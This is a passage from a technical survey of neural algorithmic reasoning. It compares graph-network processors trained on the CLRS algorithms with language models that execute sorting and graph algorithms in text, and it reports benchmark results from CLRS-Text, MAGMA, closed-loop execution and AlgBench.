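| Knuth-Morris-Pratt | 19.51% | 51.61% | 65.67% | Quicksort |
| Quicksort | 64.64% | 75.10% | 88.43% | Breadth-first search |
| Strongly connected components | 43.43% | 48.48% | 73.39% | Task scheduling |
| Binary search | 77.58% | 69.30% | 79.17% | Quickselect |
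| Bubble sort | 67.68% | 52.94% | 70.30% | Task scheduling |
| Jarvis' march | 91.01% | 74.51% | 94.44% | Kruskal's algorithm |

Networks trained on pairs of tasks scored higher than networks trained on a single task for all 15 tasks, averaging 84.03% against 73.63%. Training on all thirty tasks averaged 75.30%. Li and colleagues had left out tasks that suffered badly from joint training, so these averages overstate its benefit. They also did not try randomly chosen partners, so it is unclear whether breadth-first search helps quicksort because the two have something in common or because almost any second task keeps the processor from overfitting to the first.

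By 2026, one block trained on all thirty tasks did about as well as thirty separate blocks. Mohsenvand's shared block averaged 97.20% over three runs, against 97.04% for the separate blocks. But the shared block had two advantages. It received the task-scheduling deadlines divided by the input size, and on depth-first search it ran for as many rounds as the graph has nodes, which raised its score on that task from 73.03% to 79.62%. When it ran for eight rounds on every task, as the separate blocks did, it averaged 96.92%, slightly below their average even with the rescaled deadlines. An earlier shared block without either change averaged 96.87%.

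Sharing did not obviously save computation either. The final shared block trained for about 13 hours on one of Nvidia's largest chips, while thirty separate blocks take about 32 hours in total on a much smaller one. More importantly, all thirty algorithms were in the training data, so these results don't show that a trained processor can handle a new one. He and colleagues list handling a new algorithm from a description or a few examples as one of the field's goals.

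### A frozen processor on raw data

In Veličković and Blundell's frozen-processor proposal, mentioned earlier with the rail networks, the algorithm stays the same and the inputs change. For route planning, the steps are as follows.

1. Choose an algorithm A that would solve the task if the data were clean, here a shortest-path algorithm.
2. Generate artificial graphs x with known edge weights, run A on them, and train an encoder f, a processor P and a decoder g until g(P(f(x))) ≈ A(x).
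3. Discard f and g, and freeze P.
4. Add a new encoder f′, which turns raw data r about each road, such as traffic records and weather, into vectors of the length that P expects. Add a new decoder g′ for the answer that the task requires.
5. Train f′ and g′ on real examples, so that g′(P(f′(r))) matches the routes that turned out best. The gradient passes back through P without changing it.

Real datasets are often small, and a processor that is free to change could fit them by losing the algorithm. Freezing prevents this.

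The benefit should come from the vectors, which can hold both the average and the uncertainty of a road's travel time. Suppose one road takes either 10 or 30 minutes, with equal probability, and another always takes 22. If a predictor must give the solver a single number per road, it gives 20 and 22, and the solver picks the first road. A traveller whose train leaves in 25 minutes should take the second. However, the frozen processor has trained only on exact weights, so it may not use the extra information sensibly. The results of Xhonneux and colleagues on freezing give reason for caution, although their processor had the harder task of running a different algorithm.

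Mohsenvand's experiment with family stories uses nearly the same method on CLUTRR, a benchmark of short stories written by crowd workers. Each story states some family relations, and working out how two people are related requires combining 2 to 10 of them. The processor learned a table of rules, such as that a mother's mother is a grandmother, from the answers to stories with two relations. Mohsenvand then froze the rule table and used a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters to read the text. The results table is for training stories of up to four relations.

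| Set-up | Test stories answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Language model alone, reasoning step by step | 33.3% |
| Language model's reading of the relations, combined by the frozen rules | 56.5% |
| New encoder on the language model, trained through the frozen rules | 64.6% |
| True relations given to the processor | 99.1% |

The new encoder is a linear function with about 75,000 weights. It started from the language model's own reading and was then trained only on the stories' final answers, without labels for the relations. The 8-point gain shows that training on errors in the answer can improve the input to a frozen processor, as Veličković and Blundell hoped. But the encoder became worse at naming the stated relations, getting 77% to 79% right, compared with 89% for the language model's own reading. It also used the names of relations that no story mentions as codes that lead the rule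 table to the right answer.

### Planning, blood vessels and computer networks

He and colleagues name three areas where neural algorithmic reasoning has shown practical value: reinforcement learning, computational neuroscience and the configuration of computer networks.

Deac and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners*, used a processor that imitates value iteration. This algorithm calculates how much reward an agent can expect from each state s by repeating

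V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], with the sum over next states s′

Here r is the immediate reward, p is the probability that action a leads to state s′, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The rule gathers values from neighbouring states and takes a maximum, so it suits message passing. But it needs a full table of states and rewards, which an agent playing a video game from the screen does not have.

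Deac and colleagues trained the processor on artificial problems where the table is known. In the game, an encoder turns the screen into a vector, and a learned model predicts the vector that each action would lead to. The processor passes messages over this small graph of imagined states, and its output helps choose the action. Earlier planners predicted a single value for each imagined state and ran value iteration on those numbers, so comparing the new agent with them tests the algorithmic bottleneck directly. In eight settings with little training data, drawn from control problems, navigation and Atari games, the new agent learned more from the same experience than those planners or agents that did not plan.

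Numeroso and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained a processor on artificial graphs to find both the largest flow that a network can carry from one point to another and the smallest cut, which is the set of edges with the least total capacity whose removal separates the points. The largest flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut. They then used the processor to classify blood vessels in the brain, whose type probably depends on how blood flows through them. It did clearly better than the alternatives without this training, and learning both problems together was essential to the gain.

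The networking application trains a neural network for a single hard task instead of reusing a processor. In *Learning to Configure Computer Networks with Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2022) trained a model to propose router settings that make traffic follow an operator's requirements. Exact solvers can search for such settings but become very slow on large computer networks. The model was up to 490 times faster, and its settings met a little over 93% of the requirements on average.

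### Why not simply run the algorithm?

He and colleagues want every paper to answer this question, and they describe where a learned procedure could have an advantage. The inputs may be noisy, incomplete or produced by another network. The objective may be known only from demonstrations or preferences, as in chip design, where engineers weigh qualities that are hard to put into a formula. The problems may also come from a narrow range, such as daily deliveries to the same addresses, which a network can learn to exploit while a classical algorithm is designed for the worst case. A network also runs many problems at once on a graphics card and passes gradients back to whatever comes before it.

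He and colleagues also see little use for a learned procedure when a task only requires mapping inputs to answers. An ordinary network can learn that mapping without any algorithm.

They ask for evidence beyond accuracy. A paper should name the advantage it expects and say whether it comes from the algorithm's structure, the use of a network, or both. It should compare the network with the strongest competing method for the same purpose, including classical solvers, and report running time, the resources used in training, behaviour on changed inputs, and how often the answers break a hard constraint.

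The applications meet these demands to different degrees. Planning has the strongest case because the inputs are raw images, the expected advantage is learning from little data, and the comparison includes agents that run the real algorithm. For network configuration, the claimed advantage is speed, measured against exact solvers. The failures are also reported, and they are too frequent for an operator who needs every requirement met. Training on flow problems helps with classifying brain vessels, but only the vessel type is scored, so the result is weak evidence that the network calculates flows in real tissue.

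Mohsenvand's story experiment includes such comparisons, and not all of them favour its method. Without hand-written rules, the larger model GPT-4o scores 57.6% to 61.9% on the stories, slightly below the 64.6% for the small model with its trained encoder. An ordinary logic solver with rules written by experts reaches 67.7% when given GPT-4o's reading of the stories. GPT-5 reaches 73.2% when asked directly, with no separate processor.

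A network can also be trained through an exact solver, which weakens the argument that a learned processor is needed to provide gradients. One method runs the solver, changes the costs slightly in a direction based on the error, runs it again, and uses the difference between the two solutions as a gradient. The main remaining argument for a learned processor is that it accepts more than one number per edge. He and colleagues propose testing this on maps from the video game *Warcraft*, where a network has to find the cheapest path from the image alone. The existing approach predicts a cost for each piece of terrain and gives the costs to an exact shortest-path algorithm. He and colleagues leave open whether a learned shortest-path processor would do better.

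## How well do language models execute the same algorithms in text?

Graph networks for the CLRS benchmark need an encoder and a decoder for every algorithm, but a language model does not, because the input, trace and answer all fit into one string of text. The model reads this text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or a digit, and writes its output one token at a time. The general training data of large models also includes many programs for these algorithms, so the models can attempt a sort or a graph search without special training.

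### From a graph trace to a string

*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (Markeeva, McLeish and colleagues, 2024) describes a generator that turns the traces of the thirty CLRS algorithms into text. For insertion sort on the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the generated text has five parts.

| Part | Text | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | insertion_sort | Prompt |
| Input | key: [5 2 4 3 1] | Prompt |
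| Starting state | initial_trace: [5 2 4 3 1] | Prompt |
| Trace | The whole list after each of the first three insertions, beginning with [2 5 4 3 1] | Model |
| Answer | [1 2 3 4 5] | Model |

The fourth insertion produces the answer, so the trace has only three lists. The graph version stores predecessor pointers and two marks at every step, while the text version contains only the list. For every algorithm with a trace, the generator prints only the variable that becomes the answer, because printing more would quickly fill the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Steps in which nothing changes stay in the trace because they show the model how long it should work on the problem.

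A text trace that prints only one variable leaves out some of the algorithm's intermediate steps. In the Bellman-Ford example, the source is node 0, and two routes lead to node 3. The route through node 1 has length 1 + 2 = 3, and the route through node 2 has length 2 + 2 = 4. The parent list changes from [0 0 0 3 4] to [0 0 0 1 2], which correctly makes node 1 the parent of node 3, but the trace doesn't include either length. The model has to compute and compare both lengths internally before it writes the digit 1, whereas a graph network trained on the CLRS hints also learns to predict the distances.

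Traces grow quickly with input size, even when they record only one variable. Insertion sort writes n − 1 lists of n numbers, which is 240 numbers for 16 items and 4,032 for 64. Floyd-Warshall writes an n × n table of pointers about n times, which is about 1,000 numbers for 10 nodes and 262,000 for 64. Markeeva and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model with a context window of 8,192 tokens. Its training examples went up to 31 items for insertion sort, but only 10 nodes for Floyd-Warshall and 5 for finding bridges in a graph.

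### Between and beyond the training sizes

Markeeva and colleagues define reasoning as a robust procedure for solving instances of a problem, so a model that reasons should do about equally well on problems of any size. Nobody can be sure which problems were in a general-purpose model's training data, so the researchers chose the training sizes themselves and left gaps. The training lists for insertion sort had 4, 5, 10, 11, 12, 15, 19, 23, 28 or 31 items. Lists of 7 or 20 items test sizes between those in training, and lists of 32 to 64 items test larger ones.

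One Gemma model was trained on all thirty algorithms, with 10,000 examples of each size. It was tested, without being able to run code, on five new sets of 125 problems for every size up to 64 that fit in the context window. An answer counted as correct only if the final list matched exactly.

They also trained a second version with randomised position encoding. A transformer receives a position number for each token, and a long trace has positions that never occur in short training texts. The second version received random position numbers in increasing order, drawn from a range up to 10,000, so even short texts had high position numbers. Ibarz and colleagues had used random positions for a similar reason in graph networks.

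Randomised positions improved accuracy on unseen sizes, but the benefit faded quickly above the largest training size, where the models "barely extrapolate at all". In 2024, the trained Gemma did better than Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was given two solved examples in the prompt and had no training on the traces. Gemma's advantage was mostly limited to the range of sizes in its training data.

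Markeeva and colleagues contrast this with graph networks, which handle inputs four times larger than those in training, and suspect that writing one token at a time causes the difference. They did not test this explanation, and the two kinds of model were also scored differently. The network of Ibarz and colleagues got 78% of the pointers right on 64-item insertion sorts. If its errors were independent, it would get a whole list right with probability 0.78⁶⁴, or about one in eight million, so it would also score zero under exact matching. The hidden distances and path lengths are another possible cause. However, Altabaa and colleagues' comparison of written-out steps with a supervised internal state supports the contrast.

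### Intermediate stages: MAGMA

*Are Large-Language Models Graph Algorithmic Reasoners?* (Taylor, Cuturrufo and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAGMA, a benchmark that scores every stage of a run and so shows where a model goes wrong, which exact matching of the final answer does not. It uses breadth-first search, depth-first search, Dijkstra, Floyd-Warshall and Prim from the CLRS generator, on graphs of 5 to 15, 20 or 50 nodes. Each run becomes a conversation in which every question asks for the next state. The conversation already contains the correct earlier steps when the model answers, so MAGMA tests models under teacher forcing.

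Taylor and colleagues trained Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters either on the final answers alone or on the algorithm's steps as well. Training on the steps greatly improved accuracy on the steps and improved the final answers on most algorithms. The benefit was largest for Dijkstra, Floyd-Warshall and Prim, whose traces are longer. The final answers did not improve on breadth-first search, and they got somewhat worse on depth-first search even though the steps improved. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was only prompted, did much worse than the small trained models.

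Two findings resemble results from graph networks. Models trained on answers alone often seemed to give the final answer when asked for an intermediate one, much like the insertion-sort network whose state already contained the sorted order after a few steps. Adding more of the CLRS hints to the questions, such as the contents of the queue, lowered accuracy. The results provide little evidence about performance on inputs larger than those in training, since each graph size had its own training examples.

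### One action at a time

A model that is always given correct earlier steps never has to continue from its own mistakes. *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (Podstawski, 2026) measured how much this matters. In closed-loop execution, the model reads a description of the graph and the current state, then writes one short action. For Prim's algorithm, the action is the next edge to add to the tree. An ordinary program updates the state and gives it to the model, which writes the next action. If the model makes a mistake, all later states contain it.

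Podstawski trained two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, separately on six algorithms, using 900 training graphs and 150 test graphs of 20 to 30 nodes for each algorithm. Without this training, the models completed no correct runs in 1,800 attempts, and asking them to reason first did not help.

The table shows two scores for the trained Llama model. The first is the share of correct actions when the program supplies the true state at each step. The second is the share of runs with a correct final answer when the model works from its own earlier actions. The next column shows the second score expected if errors were independent, which is the first score raised to the power of the average number of steps (24 or 25).

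| Algorithm | Llama, single actions | Llama, whole runs | Whole runs if errors were independent | Qwen, whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.90% | 97.33% | 97% | 95.33% |
| Depth-first search | 99.84% | 96.00% | 96% | 94.00% |
| Greedy colouring | 98.77% | 80.00% | 73% | 86.00% |
| Prim's spanning tree | 93.90% | 41.33% | 21% | 14.67% |
| Borůvka's spanning tree | 92.70% | 21.33% | 16% | 25.33% |
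| Dijkstra | 83.54% | 13.33% | 1% | 17.33% |

(Greedy colouring gives each node in turn a colour that none of its neighbours has. Borůvka's algorithm joins separate pieces of the tree by their lightest connecting edges.)

A model with 93% accuracy per action fails most runs of 24 steps. Compounding errors are enough to explain this, because the models completed at least as many whole runs as independent errors would predict. The gap between per-action and whole-run accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model becomes less accurate after a mistake, as Podstawski also points out. Errors can also cluster. Qwen's 96.99% accuracy on single breadth-first steps would give only 46% correct runs if errors were independent, but 95.33% of its runs were correct, so most of its errors fell in a few graphs.

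In failed runs of the Llama model, the first error came on average at step 21 for Borůvka but between steps 4 and 5 for Dijkstra. A program that fixed every wrong action would have to make about four corrections per Dijkstra run.

Some of the spanning trees scored as wrong may be correct. The edge weights are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so a graph can have several minimum spanning trees, but only the one that the reference program finds is scored as correct. Such ties do not explain the Dijkstra result, because that task is scored on distances, and each node has only one shortest distance. For Dijkstra, the model has to calculate the new distances as well as choose the node. In GNARL, the graph network that also takes one action at a time, ordinary code does this arithmetic.

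Training and test graphs had the same range of sizes, so the 97% on breadth-first search does not show that the model could search a larger graph.

### Larger models that have only a prompt

Large reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate text before answering, do far better than GPT-4o did. Most published tests of them mix several skills, such as recognising which algorithm fits, recalling it, reading a graph from text and carrying out the steps.

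Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, wrote the procedure into the prompt so that models did not have to recall anything. Each step applies one arithmetic operation to earlier results. With inputs 6 and 2, a five-step procedure might add them (8), subtract the second input (6), divide by the second input (3), multiply by the first result (24) and subtract the second result (18). Average accuracy over 15 open models fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Accuracy fell by more than 55 percentage points for Kimi-K2.5, the largest of the models, with about 1.1 trillion parameters.

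Besides making arithmetic errors, models often stopped before the last step or gave no answer. Among those that showed their steps, the share of steps completed before the first mistake fell from 89% to 28%, or about 27 steps of a 95-step procedure. Accuracy also fell by almost 24 points when steps could use results from up to seven steps earlier instead of only the latest one. The test is harsh because the final number has to match to three decimal places after as many as 95 operations, some of them divisions by zero.

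For *AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), experienced competitors wrote more than 3,000 new problems, each for one of 27 algorithms. The prompt names the algorithm and forbids running code. The table gives the scores of three strong models on some of the algorithms. The first five rows are tasks also found in the CLRS benchmark.

| Algorithm | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Gemini 3 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
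| Binary search | 89% | 95% | 94% |
| Breadth- and depth-first search | 87% | 78% | 80% |
| Shortest paths from one source | 78% | 73% | 78% |
| Minimum spanning tree | 69% | 61% | 64% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 38% | 39% | 40% |
| Dynamic programming on trees | 18% | 18% | 20% |

DeepSeek's model averages 92% on what Sun and colleagues call non-optimised algorithms (graph search, recursion and bit operations, among others) and 49% on globally optimised ones, which are mainly dynamic programming. A problem counts as solved if any one of several attempts is right, which makes the scoring more generous, but the limit of 32,000 tokens per answer makes the test harder. A full Floyd-Warshall trace for 32 nodes has 32,768 numbers, so on larger graphs no model could write out the whole table at every step.

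In many dynamic programming errors, a model set up the right table and began to fill it, then broke off to look for a better method. Sun and colleagues blame reinforcement learning that rewards varied text and discourages the predictable numbers and brackets that a table needs. They show that such tokens often occur close to the points where a model changes its method, but they did not test whether training a model differently removes the problem.

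Longer inputs also reduce accuracy. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models solved fewer than half of the problems on graphs of more than 120 nodes. Accuracy also fell when the graph stayed the same and only its description became wordier, so some of the difficulty lies in handling the text. The models made errors in single steps, made memory errors, and spent long stretches on self-checking that seldom corrected anything.

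Accuracy also depends on how the graph is written. *GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same graphs written as prose, as structured text, as a table of all pairs of nodes and as lists of neighbours. When models had to decide whether two nodes of a sparse graph were connected, average accuracy ranged from 60.5% to 89.1% depending on the format. The effect was smaller in the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which averaged between 87.4% and 90.2% over all tasks. Supplying all four formats at once lowered accuracy in all three models tested this way.

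These tests mostly used models from 2025, and newer ones have improved quickly on at least one task. In GraphWalks, which OpenAI used to test GPT-5, a model gets a long list of edges and must find the nodes that a breadth-first search reaches at a certain depth. For prompts below 128,000 tokens, AI Stats' *graphwalks bfs lt 128k* lists 77.3% for o3 from April 2025 and 78.3% for GPT-5 from August. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS <128k* lists 94.0% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released that December. Longer prompts remained harder, and the highest score in LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* is 80.0%, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.4% for GPT-5.5. Such prompts can list thousands of edges, while the largest graphs of Zhang and colleagues had about 400.

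Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since the older tests, so the low scores in those tests are a poor guide to what the newest models can do. But the GraphWalks results cover only breadth-first search, which is the easiest CLRS task for graph networks.

### Text traces and graph networks compared

Graph networks, text traces and closed-loop execution divide the work differently.

| | Graph network on CLRS | Text trace | Closed-loop execution |
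|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Updates all nodes at once | Writes out the next state token by token | Writes one action |
| State between steps | Vectors, often with predicted hints | Everything written so far | Exact, in an ordinary program |
| What it gets in advance | The number of steps, and which value belongs to which node or pair | The algorithm's name and the starting state | The full current state, and a signal when the run is over |
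| Typical errors | Drifting states, blurred choices | Wrong or missing items, hidden arithmetic, stopping early | Wrong choices, which then affect later states |

Each step takes much more computation in text. To sort 64 items with insertion sort, a graph network runs 63 rounds with 64 × 64 messages each, or 258,048 messages. A language model that uses one token per number runs its whole network 4,032 times, and each new token attends to all earlier ones, so every attention layer processes about 8 million pairs of tokens. Gemma 2B has about 2 billion parameters, compared with under 200,000 in Mohsenvand's model for one task.

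Most of the written numbers are copies, since an insertion changes only part of the list. But a number dropped from one list will usually be missing from all later ones. To get all 4,032 numbers right in 90% of runs, a model would have to make fewer than one error in about 38,000 numbers, if errors were independent. In closed-loop execution, the program keeps the state, so the model doesn't have to copy it.

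Text also has an advantage over vectors, because writing a state in tokens from a fixed set rounds it, much as the discrete networks do after every step. A small error inside the model therefore either disappears or becomes a visible wrong digit, instead of building up unseen as it does in a graph network's drifting vectors. The text can still mislead a reader, because CLRS-Text scores only the final list and a model may write a correct answer after a faulty trace.

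Graph networks have an advantage because they are given more information at the start. A language model has to determine when the trace ends and work out from brackets and spaces which number belongs to which node.

### Running the steps or writing a program

A language model that can run code can sort a list more easily by writing a short program, which the computer executes without error at any size. Markeeva and colleagues disabled code execution because programs for the thirty textbook algorithms are widely available on GitHub, so success with code would mainly show that a model can reproduce a well-known program. A system that runs code also falls outside the definition of neural algorithmic reasoning that He and colleagues propose.

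Models can be much more accurate when they write and run code than when they answer in text. Xu, Wang and colleagues cite a method in which a model designs an algorithm, codes it and runs it, with accuracy of 92.7% to 99.9% on five existing sets of graph problems. In their own test, where models had to answer without code, o3-mini scored 98.66% on the easier problems but 75.09% on the harder ones, which include most tasks on dense graphs. The problem sets differ, so these figures don't directly measure how much code helps.

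Podstawski's experiment lies between these two cases, since a program updates the state while the model decides what to do. If the program also calculated the distances, the model would only have to choose the nearest unvisited node in Dijkstra's algorithm. That choice is a simple minimum, and if the program made it too, no model would be needed.
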